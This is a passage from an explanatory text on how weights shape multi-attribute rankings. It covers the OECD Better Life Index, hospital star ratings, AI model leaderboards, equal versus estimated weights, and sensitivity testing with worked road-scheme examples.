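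The sample is a bigger problem. The site had received more than eight million visits, and users had shared fewer than two sets of weights per hundred visits. The OECD could not tell whether one person had shared several times. Only 41% of the users were women and about 10% were 55 or older, and Balestra and colleagues assume that most were highly educated. They chose not to correct for age and gender because doing so could make the sample worse in other ways. For example, in a country where women have more education than men, counting women more heavily would tilt the results further towards the educated.

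About 4,000 users also rated their satisfaction with each part of their own lives. For nine of the eleven topics, people who were more satisfied gave the topic more weight. People may work hardest at what they value, or they may come to value what they have, and the data don't show which. Either way, a government should not assume that people give high weights to the topics they are unhappy with. The 130,000 responses are ratings of eleven labels by visitors who chose to share them, so they don't establish how the public would trade one outcome for another.

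### Hospital ratings for particular patients

The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) gives hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars. Its 2016 formula combined 57 measures into seven areas: mortality, safety, readmissions, patient experience, timeliness, effectiveness and efficient use of medical imaging. Four areas were weighted 22% each and the other three 4% each. HealthDay (2018) reports that CMS chose these weights to fit its existing policies and priorities.

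Rumball-Smith, Gurvey and Friedberg (2018), in *Personalized Hospital Ratings*, objected that fixed weights express the preferences of the people who create a rating rather than those of patients. A woman giving birth and a man having knee surgery want different things from a hospital. Friedberg told FierceHealthcare that a maternity patient may care less about readmission rates than other patients do. Friedberg thought a single score made sense when reports were published on paper, but that every public score should now let people change the weights.

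*Personalized Hospital Performance Report Card* (Friedberg and Gurvey, 2018), published by the US research organisation RAND, is a working example. The user rates each of seven areas as "unimportant" (0 points), "minimally important" (4), "quite important" (22), "very important" (50) or "extremely important" (100), and the software divides each area's points by the total. Five labels for seven areas give 78,125 possible settings, and the researchers recalculated the stars for all of them.

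The designers also make a judgement when they choose the points for each label. The 4 and the 22 match the government's weights and so let a user reproduce the official rating, but they make the steps between labels uneven. If a patient calls mortality extremely important and everything else quite important, mortality gets 100/232, or 43% of the weight. If the five labels stood for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, the same answers would give it 25%.

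Friedberg accepts that most patients cannot say how much they value something like "effectiveness of care". He suggests asking which procedure they are considering and deriving the weights from the answer. Patients can answer that question, but the rating organisation then has to decide which weights suit each procedure, such as a birth. The tool should therefore let users see and change those weights.

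Users also cannot add a missing attribute by changing the weights. The RAND tool kept the rest of the government's method, so the user can only shift emphasis among measures that CMS picked for hospitals in general. *Properties of the Overall Hospital Star Ratings and Consumer Choice* (2021) concludes that the official stars may be of limited value to patients who need a specific kind of care.

The best evidence on whether people choose better with their own weights comes from a trial in a Californian hospital, reported in *Personalizing Nursing Home Compare and the Discharge from Hospitals to Nursing Homes* (Mukamel, Amin and colleagues, 2016). The trial randomly assigned 225 patients who were leaving for a nursing home to two groups. In one group, 118 patients or their families received a tablet with an app that explained each quality measure, asked which ones mattered and how much, and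 then sorted the local homes. The other 107 patients went through the usual process, which typically means a list of names, addresses and phone numbers.

The group with the app was 0.4 standard deviations more satisfied with the decision and had 1.8 times the odds of going to the home with the most official stars in the area. They also chose homes farther from where they lived, an average of 7.9 miles away compared with 6.2, although this difference was only weakly significant. The trial supports the whole package of explanation, early access and personal weights, but it cannot isolate the effect of the weights because the comparison group typically got no information about quality.

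### Weights that nobody set

LMArena, renamed Arena in January 2026, ranks AI language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models side by side and votes for the better one. Each vote counts toward the overall ranking, so a topic's weight is roughly its share of the votes, even though the ranking has no sliders or stated weights.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 of these votes, cast on 53 models between April and July 2025, into a hierarchy of topics. About 30% concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Another 205 were versions of one question about how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The weight of each topic in the ranking depended on who happened to visit and what they typed, rather than on a designer's decision.

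Jung and colleagues then ranked the models separately within each of 53 topics and compared each ranking with the overall one, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering and home maintenance, but only 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models, made by Anthropic, was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Topic rankings are noisier because they use fewer votes, which may explain part of the difference, although the researchers adjusted for small samples. Building web pages is a programming task, so even programmers cannot assume that a ranking based mostly on programmers' prompts fits their own work.

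Their remedy is an interface in which users pick topics from the hierarchy, exclude subtopics, give some topics more weight and watch the ranking change. Users can also open the prompts behind any score. Ten people with experience of building or evaluating AI systems each spent 45 minutes with a researcher, using the interface to choose among ten models for a particular use, such as a tutoring chatbot.

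Reading the prompts mattered as much as setting the weights. One participant thought a broad category was relevant, then found that its subtopics had nothing to do with the task. Another dismissed a model's perfect record in mathematics education because it came from too few votes. One expected a Claude model to win but found that a Gemini model did better on the chosen topics. These reactions are useful, but the study had no comparison group and did not check whether anyone ended up with a better model.

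The researchers warn that user-set weights can reflect narrow aims, incomplete understanding or an organisation's biases. If the ranking updates instantly, users may also be tempted to adjust the weights until their favourite wins and then present the result as an analysis. One participant planned to show colleagues the priorities and the ranking together to explain why a model was "the best" for the team. This is good practice if the priorities were set before the ranking was seen.

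Changing the weights also doesn't change the measurements. When one mathematical answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. A user who puts all the weight on mathematics therefore gets a ranking of models by how much people liked their mathematical answers, and would need a separate measure of correctness to find the most accurate model.

### Equal weights as a default

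Equal weights are the usual default, and a reasonable one. With any other set, users may ask why the designer weighted, say, health above housing. Equal weights are also easy to explain, and most users can recognise them as a placeholder.

Equal weights are not neutral, though, as the prices they implied for the three roads showed. They also depend on how the designer divides up the list. Three of the eleven topics in the Better Life Index concern material conditions (income, jobs and housing), so equal weights give material conditions 27% of the total weight. If the OECD merged income with jobs, that share would fall to 20%, even if users' priorities stayed the same.

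The same problem affects checklists for grading AI models' answers. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly ending, each of which counts as much as getting the capital right. In another example, a vague answer wins because three overlapping criteria all reward the same recommendation.

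The default weights matter because users seem to replace them only partly, though there is little direct evidence. *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (2017) describes an experiment in which voters set an importance weight for each part of a budget, starting from 5. Voters rarely moved a weight below 5 and raised others instead, so the average weights were far more balanced than those implied by the other voting methods in the experiment. The researchers suggest that voters may have thought high ratings would make their opinions count for more. They propose rescaling the weights visibly as the sliders move, or showing no starting value.

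This habit limits what a user can express. If every slider runs from 0 to 10 and starts at 5, a user who only moves sliders up can never give one attribute more than twice the weight of another. In the road example, such a user could only value a prevented injury at between £0.625m and £2.5m. A planner who values it at £3.75m could not express that value without lowering the cost slider, and nothing on the screen would indicate this.

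Starting with empty sliders avoids anchoring users to preset weights, but they must do more work before they see anything, and some will leave. A compromise is to ask users first to rank the swings by importance, then calculate starting weights from that order. If a page must show a ranking at once, opening with several rankings under clearly different weights is more honest than opening with one under equal weights.

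### Seeing more than one set of weights

Sliders show the result for one set of weights, but not whether a slight change to one of them would change the winner. One improvement is to put a coloured strip behind each slider, showing which option wins at each weight. For the three roads, if cost and time always share the remaining weight equally, the strip behind the injury slider would show scheme C in first place up to a weight of 0.42 and scheme B beyond it.

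A strip can also mislead, because it covers only a single line through the triangle of possible weights. Scheme A never appears on this one, although it wins when cost has a weight of 0.6 and injuries 0.3. *WeightLifter* (Pajer, Streit and colleagues, 2016) is software that shows whole regions of the weight space for up to ten attributes. Users can find the weights under which a given option ranks high, and remove options that do not rank high enough under any weights they consider plausible. The researchers start from the observation that weights are abstract and that people often set them by vague intuition.

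Engineers in the car industry used a deployed version. Their comments, and early reactions from decision-makers in other fields, suggest that it made the work faster and users more aware of uncertainty. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether decisions improved. The display is most useful to someone who is unsure whether to give an attribute a weight of 0.3 or 0.4 and wants to know if the difference matters.

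### Working backwards from a ranking

People who cannot state weights may still know which options they prefer. *Podium*, a prototype that Kalidindi, Wall and colleagues describe in *Podium*, lets the user drag some rows of a table into order and then infers the weights. For every pair that the user has ordered, the software subtracts the lower row's figures from those of the higher one. It looks for weights w that satisfy

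w · (higher row − lower row) > 0

for as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for each violation. This technique is a ranking version of the support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of data. The software then applies the weights to the whole table.

In the developers' example, a fan of American college football places five of 128 teams in order, and the software infers weights for twelve statistics. It gives the average gain on running plays a weight of −1%, which implies that gaining less ground is better. When the fan marks this statistic as positive and recalculates, its weight becomes 7%. The five teams keep the fan's order, but Florida State, which the fan had placed near the top, ranks 49th.

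The order of five rows gives too little information to determine twelve weights, so many different sets would reproduce it. For example, if a planner drags the road schemes into the order B, A, C, her ranking fits any value above about £1.5m for a prevented injury. The software has to pick one set of weights by a mathematical rule, and the precise percentages it displays can look like weights she stated herself.

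Kalidindi and colleagues note that the model may confirm what users already believe. They see this as a way for people to examine their own biases, by finding out what would have to matter for their favourites to win. Four experts in data visualisation tried the prototype on a table of films. They found the dragging easy and liked being able to adjust the inferred weights by hand, which lets users treat the weights as suggestions to check.

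### Weights proposed by a language model

A designer can also ask a language model for the first set of weights. Yang and colleagues tested this with checklists for judging AI answers. For each of six sets of questions, they counted how often the weighted score favoured the answer recorded as preferred. All methods used the same criteria and judgements of whether each answer met them, so only the weights differed.

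| Test set | Equal weights | Weights requested directly | Weights from comparisons in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Chat-Hard | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| Precise-IF | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Weights that GPT-4.1 assigned all at once barely improved on equal weights, and did worse on two test sets. The last column shows results from Yang and colleagues' own method, which resembles the analytic hierarchy process. It prompts the model to choose the more important of two criteria, presents each pair in both orders, and has the model revise its answers if they conflict too much. The gains are consistent but modest, and the researchers tuned two settings for each test set. Most of the advantage disappeared when the model compared all the pairs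 in a single request.

These tests measure agreement with a recorded preference for each question, so they do not show whether a model can guess what a particular user values. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) tests the whole process, from choosing criteria to ranking options, on 60 legal questions with known answers. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 78.3% with instructions to follow the method, and to 81.7% with several cooperating copies of the model. These are gains of about three and five answers over the original score. Two smaller models, Mistral and Llama 3, did worse with the method than without it. All of these models are old, so the results are better evidence of how models vary than of what the best ones can do.

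*CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads customer reviews of products such as printers and has a language model propose criteria and compare them in pairs. Only 57.3% of the generated sets of comparisons were consistent enough for the analytic hierarchy process, and in the case studies the first list of criteria covered less than 60% of the review text. Users treat the model's proposal as a draft, adding criteria they find in the reviews and dragging the weights, while the software adjusts the comparisons to keep them consistent.

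The missing criteria are the more serious defect, because users can correct a weight only if its attribute is on the screen. One procurement manager the researchers interviewed found ChatGPT's reports on reviews too generic and said they left out the details that mattered. For example, designers care most about a printer's colour accuracy, while a finance department wants fast two-sided printing. A language model that knows nothing about the buyer has to guess what matters, and its guess influences the user as much as any other default would.

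### Design rules

1. Ask for weights before showing which option wins. This reduces the temptation to adjust the weights until a favourite comes first. Afterwards, let users revise freely, but keep their first answers visible.
2. Start without numbers, or with weights calculated from the user's own ranking of the swings. If a default is unavoidable, say who chose it and why.
3. Beside each slider, print the worst and best outcomes it covers, in real units, as in any other question about weights.
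4. Show every weight as a percentage that changes as any slider moves, together with at least one implied price. Users of a 0-to-10 scale may otherwise not realise that raising one topic lowers the rest.
5. Work out the most extreme weights that a user can reach with one or two movements. If putting half the weight on a single attribute takes eleven movements, few people will do it.
6. Keep the number of sliders small. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a test with 19 sliders for the values that a social media feed should favour. The more sliders people changed, the harder they found it to recognise the resulting feed. People who could move only one slider reported the least effort, but others resented limits of two or five. A sensible arrangement is to show a few broad attributes first and let users open the finer ones.
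7. Let users inspect the data behind each attribute, and drop attributes that are irrelevant to them. Where they cannot judge an attribute, ask about their situation and show the weights that follow from the answer.
8. Mark on each slider where the first place changes hands, and offer a view of the wider weight space to users who want it.
9. Beside the ranking, list what the user cannot change, including the attributes, the scales, any averages within topics, the combining rule and the date of the data.
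10. If the tool stores users' weights, record the starting position of each slider and whether the user moved it. Without that record, nobody can later tell a considered judgement of 5 from a slider that the user never touched.

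## Finding out how far weights can move a ranking

Users can change a ranking by moving the weight sliders, but the data limit which options can come first. A dominated option can never rank first alone. Scheme B dominates scheme D, the £50m road, so B's total is higher than D's whenever cost or injuries have any weight. With all the weight on time, B and D tie, and both are behind C.

### Options that can never come first

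Suppose the planners receive a proposal for scheme E, which costs £16m, prevents 5 serious injuries a year and saves 4 minutes per journey. On the scales set by A, B and C, it scores 0.4, 0.375 and 0.333. No set of weights puts E first, even though no scheme dominates it. E is cheaper and faster than B, safer and faster than A, and safer than C.

To see why, imagine a mixture made of 30% of A's scores, 35% of B's and 35% of C's.

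| | Cost score | Injury score | Time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme E | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 30% A, 35% B, 35% C | 0.51 | 0.425 | 0.408 |

The mixture beats E on all three attributes, so its weighted total is higher whatever the weights. Nobody can build the mixture, but its total is an average of the totals of A, B and C, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. At least one of the three real schemes must therefore beat E, though which one depends on the weights.

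If E cost less than about £13.8m and otherwise stayed the same, no mixture of the others would beat it on every attribute, and some weights would put it first.

A weighted sum with straight-line scales generally puts balanced options at a disadvantage. It gives the same credit for each unit of improvement, so being moderately good at everything earns no bonus over being excellent at one thing and poor at another. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) describes the extreme case with two attributes. If a small gain on either attribute always requires a big sacrifice on the other, the moderate options all fall below the straight line joining the two specialists, the options that are each best on one attribute. A weighted sum then picks one of the specialists under any weights.

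A planner can reasonably prefer E, but her preferences don't fit a weighted sum of these scores. She may think, for example, that the first few minutes saved are worth more than the last few, in which case the scores should follow a curve that flattens as more minutes are saved. A user can't make that change with weight sliders alone. If we replace every score by its square root, E wins at equal weights with 0.607, against 0.592 for C, 0.5 for A and 0.469 for B.

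Another approach is to build the ranking from many sets of weights at once. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) proposes such a rule, which can rank an option like E first even though it uses only weighted sums. But an option's rank under this rule depends on how many other options it dominates, so adding a few poor schemes just behind A could lift A to the top. Local scales have the same weakness, as scheme D showed.

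### Finding the most favourable weights

With three attributes, a planner can look for winning weights by trial and error. With eleven, she needs a linear programme, a standard calculation that makes one quantity as large as possible while respecting a list of conditions, each of them a weighted sum. Many spreadsheets can solve one. For scheme E, the programme is:

maximise d, subject to

w₁(v₁ᴱ − v₁ᵏ) + w₂(v₂ᴱ − v₂ᵏ) + w₃(v₃ᴱ − v₃ᵏ) ≥ d for every rival k,

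w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1, and no weight below 0.

Here v₁ᴱ is E's score on the first attribute and v₁ᵏ is rival k's. The left side of the first condition is E's lead over that rival, so d is E's lead over its strongest rival. If the largest possible d is positive, the weights that produce it put E first. If it is negative, E can never come first, and d measures how close it can get.

E's best possible margin over its closest rival is −0.077, at weights of 0.35 on cost, 0.41 on injuries and 0.24 on time. A, B and C then tie at 0.451 and E scores 0.374. Most solvers also report a multiplier for each rival, and these give the proportions of a mixture that beats E on every attribute, in this case 27% A, 38% B and 35% C. The planners can show E's supporters this mixture as proof that no weights put E first.

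The weights that bring E's score closest to the leader's put E last, just behind three tied rivals. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, E comes second, although B is far ahead. Finding the best possible rank takes a harder calculation, which *Rank-optimal weighting* (Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz, 2016) sets out in two steps. The first step gives every rival a variable that can equal 1 only if the chosen option scores at least as high as that rival, and finds the weights that maximize the sum of these variables. Many sets of weights usually achieve the same best rank, so the second step picks the set that gives the widest lead over the next option down. Lorenz and colleagues did this for 36 countries and eleven topics in less than a minute, using free software on a laptop.

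The limits placed on the weights affect the answer a good deal. *How Reliable are University Rankings?* (2020) uses a linear programme for each of 609 universities. Thirteen could come first if some weights were allowed to be zero, but only four could if every attribute had to have at least a minimum weight.

### Sixteen countries out of 34

Kasparian and Rolland applied these calculations to the first release of the OECD's Better Life Index, which covered 34 countries. Twelve were dominated, and sixteen could come first under some set of weights. The other six were in E's position, with no rival that beat them on everything and no weights that made them win. Two-thirds of the countries could reach the top three, while Turkey could do no better than 15th.

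A country that can come first may do so under many different sets of weights or only under unusual ones. To find out, Kasparian and Rolland drew 430 million random sets of weights and counted how often each country won. The table shows some of the results, along with each country's largest possible lead on the index's scale from 0 to 10.

| Country | Share of draws in which it came first | Largest possible lead |
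|---|---|---|
| Canada | 47% | 0.97 |
| Australia | 39% | 1.25 |
| Sweden | 10% | 0.63 |
| Iceland | 1.1% | 1.05 |
| United States | 0.6% | 2.16 |
| Korea | Below 0.01% | 0.0045 |

Canada, Australia and Sweden together won 96% of the draws, and the other thirteen potential winners won the rest. The United States could win by a wider margin than any other country, but only under a narrow range of weights.

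These figures are shares of the space Kasparian and Rolland drew weights from, though they treat them as shares of the space of all possible weights. They drew each of the eleven weights separately, between 0 and 5, so large and small draws tend to cancel out. Health, for example, gets more than 30% of the total about once in 8,500 draws. It would do so about once in 35 if every combination of weights that sum to 1 were equally likely. Their method therefore rarely tests lopsided priorities and probably understates how often a specialised country such as the United States would win.

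Kasparian and Rolland also compared the countries two at a time, using 100,000 random sets of weights. In 262 pairs the same country was ahead every time, and only 33 pairs were close, with each country ahead for 40% to 60% of the sets. They reported the 262 as half of all pairs because they counted 528 pairs. But 34 countries make 561 pairs, so the share is 47%.

They also say that no weights can reverse these 262 pairs, but that cannot be true of all of them. Putting all the weight on one topic puts the country that leads on that topic ahead, so a pair is fixed only if one country does at least as well as the other on every topic. Italy's best possible rank is 11th, so, ignoring ties, at most ten countries can beat it on every topic. Adding up the same limit for all 34 countries gives at most 106 fixed pairs. At least 156 of the 262 pairs can therefore be reversed, but only by weights so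 lopsided that 100,000 draws missed them.

The website at the time accepted only whole-number weights from 0 to 5. Kasparian and Rolland checked all 363 million possible settings and found that only ten countries could come first. Japan and Korea, which could both come first with finer weights, got no higher than 12th and 13th. This drop seems too large to be caused by rounding, since a visitor could still put all the weight on one topic or split it five to two. Lorenz and colleagues also compared whole-number and finer weights for the 2013 and 2014 data, and every country that could come first with finer weights could also do so with whole numbers.

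### Nineteen countries out of 36

In the 2014 data, Lorenz and colleagues found that 19 of 36 countries could come first under some set of weights, up from 17 the year before. The moves were often large. Poland, 26th with equal weights, comes first if safety gets 4, education gets 2 and the other nine topics get 0. Spain goes from 21st to first if health gets 5, work-life balance gets 4 and the rest get 0. Germany goes from 12th to first with a specific set of weights on six topics, but its lead is only 0.009 points out of 10, so almost any change to the weights would end it.

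Weights can move other countries less. Mexico can climb from 35th to 7th because it does fairly well on life satisfaction and poorly on most other topics. Chile can climb only from 34th to 21st because it is relatively weak on everything.

The most favourable weights were above zero on about three of the eleven topics on average. Lorenz and colleagues point out that this fits poorly with the idea that a good life has many dimensions, and suggest requiring a minimum weight on every topic. But the zeros come partly from their method. Its second step picks the weights that give a country its widest lead, which tends to favour the country's few best topics. The country might also win more narrowly with weights on all eleven.

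### Freedom or a fixed order

The OECD told visitors that they would decide for themselves what makes for a better life. Kasparian and Rolland conclude that the data largely determine the ranking, whatever weights visitors choose. Lorenz and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, because more than half of the countries come first under some set of weights. The two findings are compatible, since a count of possible winners includes countries that come first only in a tiny part of the weight space, and those countries come first in very few random draws of weights.

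Random draws of weights are a poor guide to what people want. Plenty of people have no interest in, say, civic engagement, but a random draw will almost never give a topic a weight of exactly zero, because such weights lie on the edge of the weight space, which has no volume. Someone with a chronic illness and a long commute might well put most of the weight on health and work-life balance. Spain is the right answer for her, even if random draws rarely put it first. The sliders therefore offer a real choice to visitors with such definite priorities.

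Most visitors probably don't move the weights that far. Anyone who thinks all eleven topics matter, or who moves a couple of sliders a few notches, stays near the middle of the weight space, where Canada, Australia and Sweden ranked first under almost all weightings in the 2011 data. For these visitors, Kasparian and Rolland's reading is better. A country that does well on most topics ought to come out ahead under most priorities, so a stable order is not in itself a defect. But the OECD's slogan exaggerated what the sliders could do, and the choice of topics and indicators probably affected the order more than most visitors could.

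Other rankings show a similar concentration. *Selecting universities* (2008) maps how the top three in a US university ranking change with the weights on three categories. Four regions of the map, each with its own top three, cover 99% of the possible weights.

### When weights matter little

Weights matter little when options that do well on one attribute also tend to do well on the others. In the 1970s, psychologists used this to argue against estimating weights at all. They were mostly interested in prediction, such as forecasting students' grades from test scores. The usual tool for this is regression, which finds the weights that bring the weighted sum closest to the known outcomes of past cases.

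Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proposed replacing regression weights with equal ones. If the predictors are unrelated to each other and scaled to have the same spread, using the weight a when the best weight is b loses (b − a)² of the variation that the prediction could have explained. A weight that is off by 0.1 loses only 1%. If the best weights could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, setting them all to 0.5 loses on average 1/48 per predictor, or about 6% for three predictors. Wainer printed half that figure because he forgot to divide by the width of the interval. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, mention that a colleague corrected the estimate in 1978, but they still accept the conclusion for prediction. Wainer expected the loss to be smaller when the predictors are positively correlated.

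In practice, equal weights can even predict better than regression. The table shows part of the evidence Dawes (1979) collected in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. The figures are correlations with the actual outcome, so 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient has a neurosis or a psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
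| First-year grades of graduate students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression fits the chance features of a small sample along with the real pattern, and those features don't recur in new cases. Equal weights avoid this problem because they don't depend on the sample. Dawes reports that regression needs 15 or 20 past cases per predictor before it does better than equal weights.

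### When weights matter a great deal

Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, accepted the argument for attributes that are unrelated or positively correlated. He compared totals based on equal weights with totals based on rank-sum weights for two to ten attributes, and the squared correlation never fell below about 0.79. He then showed that weights matter more when more of one attribute means less of another. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored 24 cars on eleven attributes, including fuel economy, acceleration and quietness, and several of these conflicted. Newman tried four sets of weights, and three put the Volvo 164E first. Equal weights put the BMW 530i first by 87 points to 86, although the club's own weights had placed it joint eighth.

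One narrow upset among 24 cars is modest evidence, but McClelland gave a general reason to expect more. When someone choosing a single option drops the dominated ones, the remaining options necessarily have different strengths. Attributes that are positively correlated across all the options can therefore be negatively correlated across those anyone would seriously consider.

Stillwell and Edwards demonstrate this with eight imaginary cars that have random scores on four attributes. Every pair of attributes is positively correlated across all eight cars. Four cars are dominated, and these are the other four.

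| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | 37 | 77 | 99 | 96 |
| Car 3 | 89 | 85 | 28 | 63 |
| Car 7 | 2 | 81 | 29 | 0 |
| Car 8 | 5 | 91 | 0 | 0 |

Among the survivors, attributes 2 and 3 have a correlation of −0.89. A buyer whose weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 should choose car 3, which scores 78.7 to car 2's 65.1. Equal weights choose car 2, and by her own weights she loses 17% of the value she could have had. The totals under the two sets of weights nevertheless have a correlation of 0.90, which a psychologist predicting grades would consider excellent. (Car 7 is another scheme E. It survives only because it beats car 3 by 29 to 28 on attribute 3, and a mixture of 95% car 3 and 5% car 2 beats it on everything.)

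The three roads are an unfavourable case too. The correlations are −0.80 between the cost and injury scores, −0.57 between injuries and time, and −0.04 between cost and time. Their average is −0.47, close to the lowest possible average for three attributes, −0.5. The lowest possible average is −1 for two attributes and −0.14 for eight, so conflicts between any particular pair tend to be milder in long lists. Even so, McClelland found that the possible loss from using equal weights grows with the number of attributes.

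The loss from a wrong weight depends on the shape of the trade-off. In McClelland's main example, the undominated options lie on a quarter circle, so an option can score 0.95 and 0.32 on the two attributes, or 0.71 on both, but not 1 on both. If the buyer's true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the best option is worth 0.79 to her. With equal weights she would pick the balanced option, worth 0.71, and lose about 10%. With the weights reversed she would lose 40%. But if she has the order of the weights right, even quite inaccurate estimates lose little. When the true weight on one attribute is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 gives her at least 95% of the possible value.

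David Seaver's 1973 simulations, which Stillwell and Edwards report, support the same conclusion. He generated 1,000 options with five attributes, and 100 of the options were undominated. He treated a steep set of weights as the true one and compared its totals with those from equal weights and from milder weights in the same order. Among the undominated options, the correlation with the true totals was 0.51 for equal weights and 0.96 for the milder ones. This is a good reason to ask people at least for the order of the swings.

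### Why results about prediction do not settle values

One argument for equal weights is that different weights give similar totals when the attributes are positively correlated, which is as true of roads as of grades. But the recommendation to use equal weights, because they are good enough or better than estimated ones, depends on having an outcome to check against. Wainer limits it to people "interested solely in prediction". For example, if equal weights and regression give different predictions for a student, we can wait a year and see which was right.

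Nothing comparable will happen with the roads, because nobody can measure on a finished road what preventing an injury was worth. An analyst can't say that equal weights are nearly as good as the planner's own without knowing the planner's weights, and an analyst who knows those doesn't need equal ones. Equal weights predict better than regression weights in small samples because they don't fit chance patterns in the data. That advantage disappears too, because a planner stating what she values isn't fitting weights to a sample.

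Dawes considers cases in which nobody can measure the outcome. For example, a university admitting graduate students would like to predict something like their eventual professional fulfilment, which has no good definition and would take 20 years to observe. He suggests adding up the qualities that probably contribute to it. This is reasonable because fulfilment is still a fact about the students, and some weights would predict it better than others. The same reasoning doesn't apply to weights that trade off money against injuries, because that trade-off is not a fact about the roads that weights could predict.

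Dawes then extends the argument to a decision about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker from shooting back, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate 80 bullets for stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The bullet chosen this way was better than the existing one on both stopping power and injury, and the city council accepted it. Dawes presents the case as a success for simple adding.

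It was a political success, and the new bullet was an improvement on the old one. That finding did not need weights, because the new bullet dominated the old one. Dawes notes that eight of the 80 bullets were undominated, and McClelland calculated that only three of them could win a weighted sum of stopping power and avoiding injury. The bullet that causes the least injury wins if stopping power has a weight below 0.33, a compromise bullet wins between 0.33 and 0.54, and the bullet with the most stopping power wins above 0.54.

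Equal weights on two attributes therefore narrowly select the compromise. A council member who gave stopping power a weight of 0.6 would have had good reason to want a different bullet. If injury and harm to bystanders count as separate attributes, equal weights give stopping power only a third of the total, which is almost exactly the weight at which the gentlest bullet replaces the compromise at the top of the ranking. The experts' ratings of those two kinds of harm were nearly identical, so deciding whether to list them once or twice also meant deciding how much stopping power should count.

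## Testing and reporting sensitivity to the weights

In the Denver case, the winning bullet changed at weights of 0.33 and 0.54 on stopping power. These are switching weights, the values at which the top option, or the order of two options, changes. If publishers report them, readers can check whether their own priorities would change the result.

### Changing one weight at a time

The simplest test moves one weight and lets the others keep their proportions. With equal weights on the three roads, C leads. If the injury weight becomes w, cost and time share the remaining 1 − w equally, and a scheme's total is

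w × (injury score) + (1 − w) × (average of its cost and time scores).

This is a straight line in w, so any two schemes swap places at most once. B's total is w + 0.083(1 − w) and C's is 0.8(1 − w), so they are equal at w = 0.717 ÷ 1.717 = 0.417. The coloured strip behind the injury slider would change at that point. The same calculation for the other weights gives this table.

| Weight (starting at 0.333) | New leader if the weight falls | New leader if the weight rises |
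|---|---|---|
| Cost | B, below 0.122 | A, above 0.484 |
| Injuries | None | B, above 0.417 |
| Time | A, below 0.245 | None |

Switching weights are easier to judge when converted to prices. At an injury weight of 0.417, preventing one serious injury a year is worth £1.79m, up from £1.25m at equal weights, while a minute is still worth £1.67m. Anyone who supports C must therefore believe that preventing an injury is worth less than £1.79m, or that a minute is worth more than £1.67m.

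A sensitivity test can show that changing a weight would never reverse the order of two options. In the toaster example from the Department for Communities and Local Government, Fred suspects that his favourite, the Philips, would win if evenness of toasting counted for more. His daughter doubles that weight from 15 to 30, but the Philips still trails the Tefal, which was already leading. Both have the top score for evenness, so both gain 15 points. No weight on evenness can put the Philips ahead, because a weight only separates options that score differently on that attribute.

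One-at-a-time tests miss the effect of changing several weights at once. With weights of 0.47 on cost, 0.28 on injuries and 0.25 on time, A wins by 0.540 to 0.532, although each weight is inside the range in which C leads in the table above. The cost weight has risen almost to its upper limit and the time weight has fallen almost to its lower limit, and together these changes put A ahead.

To cover changes in every direction, Soliman, Ilyas and colleagues (2011), in *Ranking with Uncertain Scoring Functions*, measure the distance from the chosen weights to the nearest set that changes the order. If d is the difference between the scores of two options on each attribute, and d̄ is the average of those differences, the distance at which the two options tie is

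Σ w·d ÷ √Σ(d − d̄)².

At equal weights, this distance is 0.144 ÷ 1.411 = 0.102 for C and B, and 0.107 for C and A. The nearest weights that end C's lead are about 0.30, 0.42 and 0.28, where B ties with C. For A and B, which rank second and third, the distance is only 0.022. The smallest change in weights that affects the winner is almost five times the smallest that affects the full order, so a report should say whether it tested the winner or the full order.

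Soliman and colleagues give an example in which a very small change in a weight alters the ranking. They rank pairs of one restaurant and one hotel in Paris by a weighted total of the restaurant's rating and the hotel's stars. Raising the weight on the rating from 0.16 to 0.17 replaces the pair in second place, though few people could choose a weight that precisely.

All these results also depend on the starting weights. The planner's trade-off answers gave weights of 0.3125 on cost, 0.5 on injuries and 0.1875 on time, which put B first. Starting from those weights, A ranks first if the cost weight rises above 0.371, well below the 0.484 in the table.

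### Testing every set of weights

Another approach is to start with no weights and find which weights would favour each option. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) proposed this in *SMAA* for groups whose members can't or won't state their preferences. The name now stands for stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. An analyst can do this by simulation.

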